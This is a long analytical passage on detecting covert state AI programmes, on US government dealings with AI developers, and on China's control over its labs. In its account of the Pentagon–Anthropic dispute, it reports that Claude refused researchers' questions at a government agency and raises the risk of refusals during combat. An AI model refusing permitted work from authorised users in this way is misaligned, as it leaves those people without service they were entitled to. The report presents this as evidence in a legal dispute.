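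Ordinary commercial secrecy also causes false alarms. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) describes a county where eighteen people signed contracts to sell land for a data centre without knowing the name of the company buying it. A foreign analyst could easily mistake such a purchase for one made by a government.

Searchers can also look for missing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and had attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. That is an upper limit for the whole world, and most of those chips probably belong to obscure companies rather than secret programmes. The gap still matters, because the 660,000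 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers took to China would fill six clusters of 100,000.

The most specific estimate of what could stay hidden comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that modelled an agreement between the United States and China to monitor AI chips. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of the group's *Additional research for Plan A*, China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it started a year before the deal. This is an 80 percent range and assumes that both sides are competent. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the project, estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips.

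The range works out to between about 20,000 and 280,000 chips out of a total of 20.2 million. Matching the computation used to train Grok 4 would take two years with the smaller number of chips and less than two months with the larger. The same discussion mentions a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, but that figure assumes a future with far more chips, because the world would need at least 107 million for 1.5 million to fall within the 1.4 percent upper limit. The group says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects. Its range is an informed guess, and there is no agreement yet under which anyone could test it.

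### What inspectors could add

Most technical work on verification assumes that states have agreed to be checked. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of the run, and inspectors would examine a sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to see whether they got matching snapshots. This works only on chips that inspectors can find, so Shavit also proposed tracking chips from the factory onwards.

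*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need. A country can use satellites, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers against a rival that refuses to cooperate. It needs the rival's consent to inspect data centres and chip factories, and rules on hardware before chips can report their own location or use.

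*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each meant to detect a violation even if the others fail. One layer uses security features inside the chips. Two use external devices, one to intercept data passing between chips and the other to measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The study covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so these layers might not detect smaller ones.

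Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip-based and device-based layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Satellite images only supplement the other layers. Intelligence is the main layer available today because it is the only one that a government may be able to use without the other side's agreement.

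Even full access to data centres would leave much of military AI unchecked. Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons face severe political obstacles. A government might let inspectors count the chips in a data centre but still refuse to show them the software in a drone.

A search can be useful even if it might fail. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies a result from cryptography to this problem: a state that must stay hidden will be deterred if the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty for being caught, exceeds what it hopes to gain. No treaty currently bans training a frontier model, so a state caught training one faces little penalty unless the project uses smuggled chips. The lack of a ban also gives states less reason to hide such a project.

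### When silence was a clue, and when it wasn't

In 1940 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside cause. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he looked through foreign physics journals in a library in Voronezh. Nobody had responded to the discovery, and the leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. He was right. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to withhold such papers. (Soviet spies had already reported on British work, so Moscow didn't depend on his letter.)

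Flyorov's inference worked because physicists had published freely until then. American AI companies already keep most of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so silence from their researchers is weak evidence of a government project. Silence would be stronger evidence in China, where several leading developers regularly publish papers and model weights. If one of those teams stopped publishing and its senior staff also disappeared from public view, an analyst should take notice, although the company might just have decided to sell its next model.

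The Manhattan Project also shows that a rival's intelligence service can penetrate a programme hidden from the public. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) recounts that Los Alamos, the town where scientists designed the bomb, appeared on no map in 1943. Soviet intelligence still had sources inside.

The "missile gap" was an error in the opposite direction. In the late 1950s American analysts had little direct evidence of how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union had, so they estimated how many it could build. Some projected 500 by 1961 or 1962. U-2 spy planes found few launch sites, but they had photographed only part of the country, and Air Force analysts argued that the Soviets had concealed others. Satellites then photographed much more of the country, and in September 1961 US intelligence reduced its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true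 number was probably lower.

A similar error had worse consequences in Iraq. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. United Nations inspectors made hundreds of visits over the following months and found no such weapons. After the invasion of 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles either, and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Many analysts had treated the lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. They had some reason to, because inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War had discovered a much larger nuclear programme than intelligence agencies had suspected. But that experience also made the agencies too ready to believe that Iraq was hiding another programme.

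The same reasoning has already appeared in discussions of AI. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* speculates that a huge command complex near the Chinese capital hides a data centre for AGI. It admits that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that China would of course conceal any, an argument that no search could disprove.

### What finding nothing is worth

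Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much an unsuccessful search should count:

belief after finding nothing = p × m ÷ (p × m + (1 − p) × c)

Here p is the probability that an analyst assigns to a hidden programme before the search, m is the chance that a real programme escapes notice, and c is the chance that the search finds no sign of a programme when none exists. The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose that p is 5 percent, m is 20 percent for a large programme, and c is 90 percent.

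In 1,000 such cases, the programme would exist in 50, and the search would miss it in 10 of those. In the other 950 there would be no programme, and 855 searches would come back clean. The programme would therefore exist in 10 of the 865 cases with clean results, so a clean result lowers the probability that it exists from 5 percent to about 1.2 percent. If the programme were small and escaped notice 70 percent of the time, it would exist in 35 of 890 cases with clean results, and the probability would fall only to about 3.9 percent.

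An alarm also calls for caution. With the large programme, the search finds 40 real cases and produces 95 false alarms, so an alarm raises the probability that a programme exists to about 30 percent. That justifies a closer look, but the suspected programme still probably doesn't exist.

The formula also shows why the argument about Beijing Military City is flawed. If a state could hide its programme perfectly, all 50 real cases would produce clean results, and finding nothing would slightly raise the belief that a programme exists, to 5.5 percent. Assuming perfect concealment therefore means that no search can count against the theory.

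A second search that finds nothing helps only if it could have detected what the first one missed. If the two searches were fully independent, the estimated probability of a large programme would fall to about 0.3 percent. Two satellite searches of the same roof aren't independent, because a disguise that works against one will probably work against the other. A satellite search combined with chip records or a human source comes closer to independence.

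### The United States, China and Russia

In the United States, a search that finds nothing is fairly strong evidence that the government has no large secret data centre. Such a site would need suppliers, grid connections and thousands of workers, and journalists and researchers already look for data centres in the country. The example's 20 percent chance that a site would escape detection is, if anything, too high. But the same search would miss a government project inside a company's existing site.

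It also couldn't reveal a finished model that a company has kept to itself. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, warns of an "undisclosed-models loophole" that could leave even the US government unaware of a developer's best system. It cites reports that a successor to Anthropic's Mythos model finished training in late June 2026. A lack of public evidence for such a model is very weak evidence that none exists.

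The verdict on China is mixed, but it has not managed to hide very large construction. In 2021 open-source researchers discovered 320 new missile silos there (Korda 2026, *Eyes in the Sky*), and silos are less conspicuous than a data centre with its own substation. A new secret campus the size of Horinger would probably attract attention too, so the lack of evidence for one is good evidence that none exists.

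Finding nothing counts for much less against a project that borrows chips from Chinese clouds or uses smuggled ones. The 70 percent chance of escaping detection is a more sensible assumption there, and an analyst who starts out 20 percent confident that such a project exists should still be about 16 percent confident after finding nothing. Public documents don't settle whether one exists. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI procurement documents that the Chinese military published, some of which show purchases of American chips. But the military would presumably withhold documents about a secret training run.

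Russia's lack of means is stronger evidence against a large hidden programme than the absence of traces. A site with 100,000 H100s would take up about 8 percent of the country's data-centre capacity, and at Russian prices the federal AI project's six-year budget would buy about a tenth of the chips. It is therefore reasonable to start with a 1 percent probability that Russia has such a programme, and a search that finds nothing lowers this to about 0.2 percent.

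Russia could much more easily adapt a Chinese open-weight model in secret. Running it would take as few as thirteen H100s, which satellites would not detect, so a search that finds nothing barely changes the probability that Russia has such a system.

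## The United States: private developers and a government that buys, supports and steers

Official orders, contracts and court records give a better view of how Washington works with AI developers than satellites, which can't show whether the government is training a model inside a company's data centre. According to these records, the government is building scientific models with outside help, buys frontier models from companies and sometimes fights those companies over how it may use the models. None of the records describes a federal body training a frontier model.

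### Does the government build models?

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is the closest the federal government comes to a program for building frontier AI itself. Its founding order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project and directs the department to create a platform for scientists, with enough computing for "large-scale model training" and with "domain-specific foundation models" for particular sciences. That wording would allow the department to train a frontier model but doesn't require it to. The order never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and it provides no money, so the work depends on what Congress appropriates.

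The department had until 21 August 2026 to show that the platform worked on at least one scientific problem. It presented the platform a month early, at a summit on 22 July, but only in a pre-recorded video. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that a "Model Access Gateway" lets researchers pick a frontier model and start work without waiting for procurement. The department would have less need for this gateway if it had its own frontier model.

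The Genesis Mission also relies on companies for computing power. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs it, has promised to speed up research a hundredfold. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026), this will require access to the AI supercomputers of Silicon Valley's largest companies. The Energy Department's partners include Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, Gil said the department is building AI supercomputers too. He also complained that coverage of the mission was sometimes "overly centric on the AI" and didn't focus enough on the science.

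Most of the mission's grants are far too small to train a frontier model. In July the department announced 278 awards worth $250 million. The largest provides $60 million over three years for nuclear energy, and the other 277 average about $690,000, roughly the price of 20 H100 chips. By October the first year's total had reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, puts the whole mission at $5 billion, so these grants would be a small part of it. Some of the rest may not be new money, though Gil disputes claims that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

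The department does have one large model under way, Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model for scientific computing that it announced in July with Arcee AI (2026), an American start-up. Arcee is to find the computing power, prepare the data and carry out both stages of training. Government scientists are to supply data, choose realistic research tasks and check the results. They don't say in the announcement who pays for the computing. The model still counts as part of a state programme because the department directs its purpose, but it is meant for long scientific tasks such as modernising old code or managing simulations.

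The department also plans to accept open-weight models from other developers (Bennet, *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026). Its own model consortium is at an earlier stage, and the consortium's first product was a package of guidance for people who use AI coding tools (ExecutiveGov, *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research*, 2026).

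Public sources can't show what happens in classified work. Jamison (2026), in *The Genesis Mission*, writes that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, will focus on "classified AI development" and "advanced model capabilities". This could mean training a model from scratch, but it could equally mean adapting a commercial model to secret weapons data, which would take far fewer chips and be the more obvious choice for a weapons agency. The intelligence agencies may be doing similar work. Even a secret frontier model would be easiest to train in a company's existing data centre.

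### The Pentagon as a customer

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gets its frontier models from companies. It began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, one of four the Pentagon awarded to frontier developers.

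Some of this use took place on classified systems, and Anthropic supplied a special version of Claude, ClaudeGov. A government can run a copy of a model on a closed network that the developer can't reach. The developer still influences what the model does, because it trained the model and can supply updates, even when it can't see how the customer uses it.

Outsiders know little about what the model did in these operations. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian article in Adevărul, relays an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Even if the report is right, "used" could mean anything from summarising documents to choosing targets.

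### Who controls Claude?

In February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the terms of use for Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that it wouldn't be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it didn't intend to do either. But the Pentagon refused any restriction, so the dispute was mainly about who had the right to decide how the model was used.

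On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally given to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The formal decision followed on 3 March. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent security risk, although replacing software in the middle of a war takes time.

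Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one designation was unlawful. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by making it in retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

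The rulings differed largely over whether the law required hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in Lin's case requires a hostile motive, and she found none. The appeals court decided that the second law, a 2018 act on federal supply chains, covers a supplier that is merely unreliable. The dissenting judge thought this law also required a hostile motive.

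The evidence before the appeals court helps show who controls a model. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one government agency, and Anthropic had told the Pentagon that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon argued that a refusal during combat could cost lives. But it dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov after the government had installed it, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes. The judges found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Anthropic had also resolved the refusals by then, which supports both sides, since the company was willing to help and the government needed that help.

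Control was therefore divided between the Pentagon, which decided where to run the model and whether to keep using it, and Anthropic, which decided how to train it and on what terms to sell it. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic but couldn't make it change those terms. Officials had discussed using the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence, but excluded the company instead.

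A customer's leverage also depends on how much the supplier needs its money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November, about 400 times the value of its Pentagon contract. The larger threat to the company is that other military contractors will drop Claude. Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, but no court has confirmed that figure.

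The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues that a supplier embedded in military systems can't keep a "private veto over lawful operations", because elected officials should decide how the country fights. Seventeen former national security officials argue in a court filing that the designation could discourage developers from building in safeguards. They also say that Hegseth announced his decision first and found the reasons later, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The two arguments are partly compatible, because one can accept that officials should decide how the country fights and still ask whether the Pentagon needed to do more than change suppliers. The answer depends on whether contractors' use of Claude was itself dangerous, a question on which the appeals court largely deferred to the Pentagon.

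The dispute was still open in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

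Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which quotes the interview, also reports his complaint that Anthropic forbids battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits Anthropic describes. In May, however, Michael had called the company's Mythos model a "separate national security moment" because it was good at finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, and the government still wanted Mythos, Anthropic's best product, even though it had excluded the company as a supplier.

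### Testing and voluntary promises

The government has less influence over models that it doesn't buy. The June 2026 order gives officials an early look at what new models can do, so they have time to prepare, for example by fixing software that a model could attack. But they get this look after the developer has finished training, so they have no say in how the company makes the model.

Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, reports that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and the government can't enforce it in court, but it could still have some effect if auditors publish what they find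 or if investors punish a company that breaks its word. Anthropic signed it four days after losing its appeal against the Pentagon, so the administration was treating the company as both a partner and a security risk.

### The "Super Intelligence Force"

The force that Trump announced on 4 October is a committee that will coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. It won't function as an AI research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

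Clayton, who leads the group, is a former corporate lawyer and financial regulator. His three vice chairs are Emil Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are among the members, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, and the outside participants include the investor David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. The administration hasn't disclosed a budget. A group of senior officials with other full-time jobs doesn't need much money, but it would need a budget to train a model.

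According to the Wall Street Journal, the force's charter leaves industry mainly responsible for managing AI's risks. The force will review how companies report hacks and other incidents to the government, and recommend improvements "under existing authorities", meaning without new powers from Congress. Its work may continue beyond 120 days or pass to a government agency, so the force could eventually become a regulator. Michael is the Pentagon official who most publicly defends Anthropic's exclusion, and his role also gives him a say in policy for the whole industry.

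The midterm elections of 3 November don't directly change the force, the accord or the June order, because none of them depends on new legislation. Congress matters more for money and for lasting rules. The Congress that takes office in January 2027 will control future funding for the Genesis Mission. Bills that the old Congress hasn't passed by then will lapse, including the House bill on superintelligence. If the 120 days run from Trump's announcement, the force's report is due around 1 February, early in the new Congress.

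### Should there be an American Manhattan Project?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a much more ambitious role for the government. The first recommendation in its annual report was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which it defined as AI at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. Congress would authorise multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its highest priority rating.

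The commission was thus proposing that the government finance and direct companies rather than replace them. The original Manhattan Project also relied on contractors, such as the chemical company DuPont, which built the reactors that made plutonium. Unlike today, the government would set the goal and pay for the work.

Security is a strong reason for central control. A federal project could require security clearances, isolated networks and armed guards to keep spies from stealing a model's weights. But Soviet intelligence had sources inside Los Alamos despite its clearances and guards, and a single project would let spies concentrate their efforts in one place. The government could also require better security at private laboratories without taking them over.

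A central project might be faster because it could pool chips that rival companies now use separately. Epoch AI's estimate for an all-out effort is 27 million H100-equivalents, more than twenty times what Colossus 2 holds. Funding is a weaker reason to centralize, since Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in one share sale. The government is also not known for speed, and the Energy Department promoted its new platform to scientists by saying they wouldn't have to wait for procurement.

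Coordination may be the best argument for a single project. American developers race one another as well as China, and a company that delays a dangerous model may lose customers to one that doesn't. A single project wouldn't face that pressure at home. A law binding every developer could also remove it, but Congress would have to pass the law and officials would need to understand the models well enough to enforce it.

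The main practical objection to a state project is that it could lose the researchers it needs. Many of the best researchers in the United States were born abroad, and more than a third of the top group are of Chinese origin. Some couldn't get clearance for secret work, and others wouldn't want it. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, a sign that some researchers care how the government uses AI. A declared race for AGI could also provoke China into speeding up its own work or trying to sabotage the American project.

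Central control would also concentrate power, and a president who controlled the most capable AI could use it against opponents. Lin's finding of retaliation suggests that this risk isn't only theoretical, although the appeals court rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim in the case before it. Private control carries a similar danger. Segal warns that companies with superintelligence could launch cyberattacks or even seize power. He favours close cooperation between the government and the laboratories, and argues that an overbearing government would slow innovation.

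On present evidence, the case for a federal takeover is weak. Stronger security rules and binding tests would provide much of the benefit without driving researchers away. The case would be stronger if companies repeatedly failed to protect their models, or if one came close to a capability that no private firm should control.

### How strong is the evidence?

The US government has a programme for scientific AI, but the public record doesn't show one for frontier models. Private companies develop those models, and the government buys, tests and tries to influence them.

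| Statement | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies use frontier models that private companies trained | Documented | Court records and the Energy Department's platform |
| The Genesis Mission aims at AI for science, and a company is training its first large model | Documented | The founding order and the joint announcement with Arcee |
| The Pentagon can exclude a developer from its supply chain | Documented, but under appeal | The ruling of 25 September |
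| No federal body is secretly training a frontier model | Estimated, probably true | The number of chips required and the lack of any public trace |
| Claude helped in the operation to capture Maduro | Claimed | Press reports that outsiders can't check |
| The accord will make AI companies safer | Claimed | Voluntary promises with no published results yet |

The estimate about secret training is much more reliable for a separate government site than for a project on a cloud company's existing chips, which a search would more easily miss.

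## China: state direction, commercial laboratories and the shortage of chips

Companies build China's leading models, as they do in the United States, but the Chinese government has more direct ways to control those companies. It can stop a researcher from leaving the country and press a company to buy Chinese chips. Under rules it proposed in October 2026, it could also decide whether a developer may release a model's weights abroad. But it can't yet supply these companies with enough good chips, which limits what any state programme could achieve.

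### Who owns the laboratories

Six developers make most of the Chinese models that compete near the frontier. The valuations below date from mid-2026 and come from the South China Morning Post and the research firm Sacra, whose figures for DeepSeek differ somewhat.

| Developer | Models | Ownership |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Its founder and his hedge fund, with outside investors since June; $52–59 billion |
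| Alibaba | Qwen | Listed technology group |
| ByteDance | Doubao | Private technology group |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Private start-up; $30 billion |
| Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai | GLM | Listed company; $95 billion |
| MiniMax | MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong; $17.7 billion |

None of the six is a state-owned enterprise, but the state has bought into at least one. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Investors had to put their money into a partnership managed by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, and got no votes. As The Decoder reports, the only exception was the national AI fund, which invested directly and kept its voting rights. (Reuters couldn't verify these terms when they first emerged, according to its report in Emirates 24/7.)

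The state's stake in DeepSeek must be small. Sacra says that Liang put in about 20 billion yuan, Tencent about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, which leaves at most 15 billion for the state fund and all other investors. At a valuation of about 351 billion yuan, the fund can own no more than about 4 percent of DeepSeek. Liang had raised his direct stake from 1 to 34 percent in April, according to company filings reported by DigiTimes. The fund therefore can't outvote him unless its shares carry special rights, but it can probably learn more about DeepSeek's plans than the other investors can.

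### What the state can make them do

Licensing is the government's oldest means of control. A company has to register a generative AI service with the internet regulator before offering it to the Chinese public. The government also subsidises data centres. American Affairs, a policy journal, contrasts this approach with that of the United States, where the federal government regulates models lightly but makes it hard to build power lines and data centres.

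The licensing now extends to exports. In October 2026 the government proposed controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, agents and computing clusters. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that a few days later DeepSeek and MiniMax completed a registration that lets them release models openly and license them overseas. Under the proposal, foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps without a permit. But the rules cover transfers of the technology itself, so they could give officials a veto over open-weight releases. If officials used that veto, the best Chinese models might disappear from public comparisons.

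The Communist Party also has a presence inside the companies. Chinese law requires firms to let party members form a branch, and the large technology groups have party committees. State-linked investors hold 1 percent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and can appoint one of its directors. How much this affects research is unknown, because the committees and the director do not publish their discussions.

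Travel limits affect researchers more directly. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that AI specialists at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad, and that officials chose whom to restrict based on importance to the country rather than rank (*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, carried by The Straits Times). By late September, officials had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the industry ministry didn't comment in May. The policy could backfire by giving ambitious engineers a reason to leave China early in their careers, before they need approval to travel.

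The Chinese government's control can extend to AI companies that have moved abroad. Beijing made Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus, even though Manus had moved from China to Singapore. It also reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China during its investigation.

Local governments also build data centres, require agencies to buy AI products and hand out "compute vouchers", which start-ups can spend on renting chips. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes how one inland city combines large computing centres with its own projects aimed at general AI. Vouchers matter much more to a small firm than to Alibaba, which runs one of the country's largest clouds and designs its own chips.

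The requirement to use Chinese chips may burden developers most. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese chipmakers are under pressure to meet up to 80 percent of the country's demand. They have 41 percent of the market, according to an IDC figure cited in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*.

Most of these powers let the state forbid things. They are less useful for making a company produce a better model, and the companies don't always behave as officials would like. In September the internet regulator was reportedly investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' requests to Claude. If they had, two of China's most prized laboratories were sending Chinese users' data to a foreign competitor without the regulator's knowledge. Beijing still has more power over its companies than Washington does. It can keep a company's founders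 in the country, whereas Washington could only exclude Anthropic as a supplier when the two disagreed.

### Does Beijing want AGI?

Chinese officials describe their AI policy as one of self-reliance and practical use. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, held a study session on AI. The state broadcaster's headline was about self-reliance and an "application-oriented approach", in a translation quoted by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued detailed guidance for "AI Plus", an initiative to spread AI through every industry. According to Meta-Guide, a reference site, the targets are 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A country could meet these targets with models well behind the frontier.

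AI Plus also appears in the party's recommendations for the current five-year plan, according to *China's AI takes off* (2026), a brief from the National University of Singapore. The government published the plan itself in March 2026. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that this is the first five-year plan since the current generation of AI became popular and the United States restricted chip exports.

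On one reading, the official account is true. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) argues that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products, such as phones that order dinner by themselves, driverless taxis and humanoid robots. They discuss AGI less than American developers do, with exceptions such as Liang and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, made the same case to a congressional committee in April.

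There are more exceptions than that, though. The newsletter High Capacity quotes Liang saying in 2024 that "our destination is AGI", and finds similar statements from the heads of Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax. With Wu, that makes five of the six developers in the table. Such talk helps founders raise money, but Liang has backed his words at some financial cost. Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek told investors it would put research ahead of short-term revenue. Liang also invested more in the June round than anyone else.

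The government may not share the founders' aims, and the case that it seeks AGI rests mainly on state-backed research. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) cites the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city government and the science ministry helped to found in 2020. The paper argues that frontier research and wide adoption reinforce each other, so emphasis on one is not evidence against pursuit of the other. CSET also argues that China pursues both, and by several routes, including AI modelled on the brain and "embodied" AI that learns by acting in the world.

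Part of the disagreement is about words. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, so a city plan that promotes it may be promoting chatbots. Embodied AI causes a similar problem. Brookings counts humanoid robots as adoption, while several leading Chinese scientists cited by CSET think robots are the most likely path to an early form of AGI, so both sides can use the same factory as evidence.

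The alternative routes also make any programme harder to find. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that China spends significant resources on approaches from scientists who doubt that ever larger language models will reach general intelligence. Some of that work may need few chips, in which case it would not show up in counts of national compute. These approaches have produced nothing publicly known that rivals a frontier language model.

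*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, takes a middle position, considering four interpretations of China's behaviour and concluding that the truth is a messy mixture of them. It finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but isn't the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley.

Much of the evidence people cite fits both readings. A government would restrict researchers' travel, invest in DeepSeek and build data centres whether it wanted AGI or just a strong AI industry. More useful evidence would come from decisions where the two aims conflict:

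- **Scarce chips.** A government in a hurry to reach AGI would give its best chips to one or two laboratories and let them import as many more as they could. Beijing has instead limited imports of Nvidia's H200 to protect its own chipmakers.
- **Open weights.** A government that expected AGI soon, and thought it decisive, would hesitate to let rivals download its best models. In October Beijing cleared two developers to publish theirs.
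- **Targets.** Rewards for reaching a level of ability would point to AGI, whereas the known AI Plus targets reward use.

The first two decisions support the adoption reading, and the chip decision is the stronger evidence because it slows the country's own leading laboratories. But the government could also have made that decision because it expects AGI in the late 2030s and wants a secure chip supply by then. Most of China's laboratories are probably trying to build AGI, while the government appears to tolerate the effort, pay for some of it and care more about adoption and self-reliance. There would be good reason to change this view if the government refused to let DeepSeek publish a model because it was too capable, or ordered laboratories to merge and pool their chips.

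### Why China can't make enough chips

Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. That is larger than the five- to sevenfold gap between the two countries' total compute, but both figures could be right if more firms share China's smaller total.

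Huawei is China's main hope of closing the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia should ship about 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty, it would be at most 6 percent. Huawei's production that year would add more than two-fifths to China's stock of roughly two million H100-equivalents, but would provide less computing power than Colossus 2.

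The shortage builds up over several steps.

**Design.** Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. On Epoch AI's scale it is weaker than its predecessor, the 910C, because Huawei shrank the chip's two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400.

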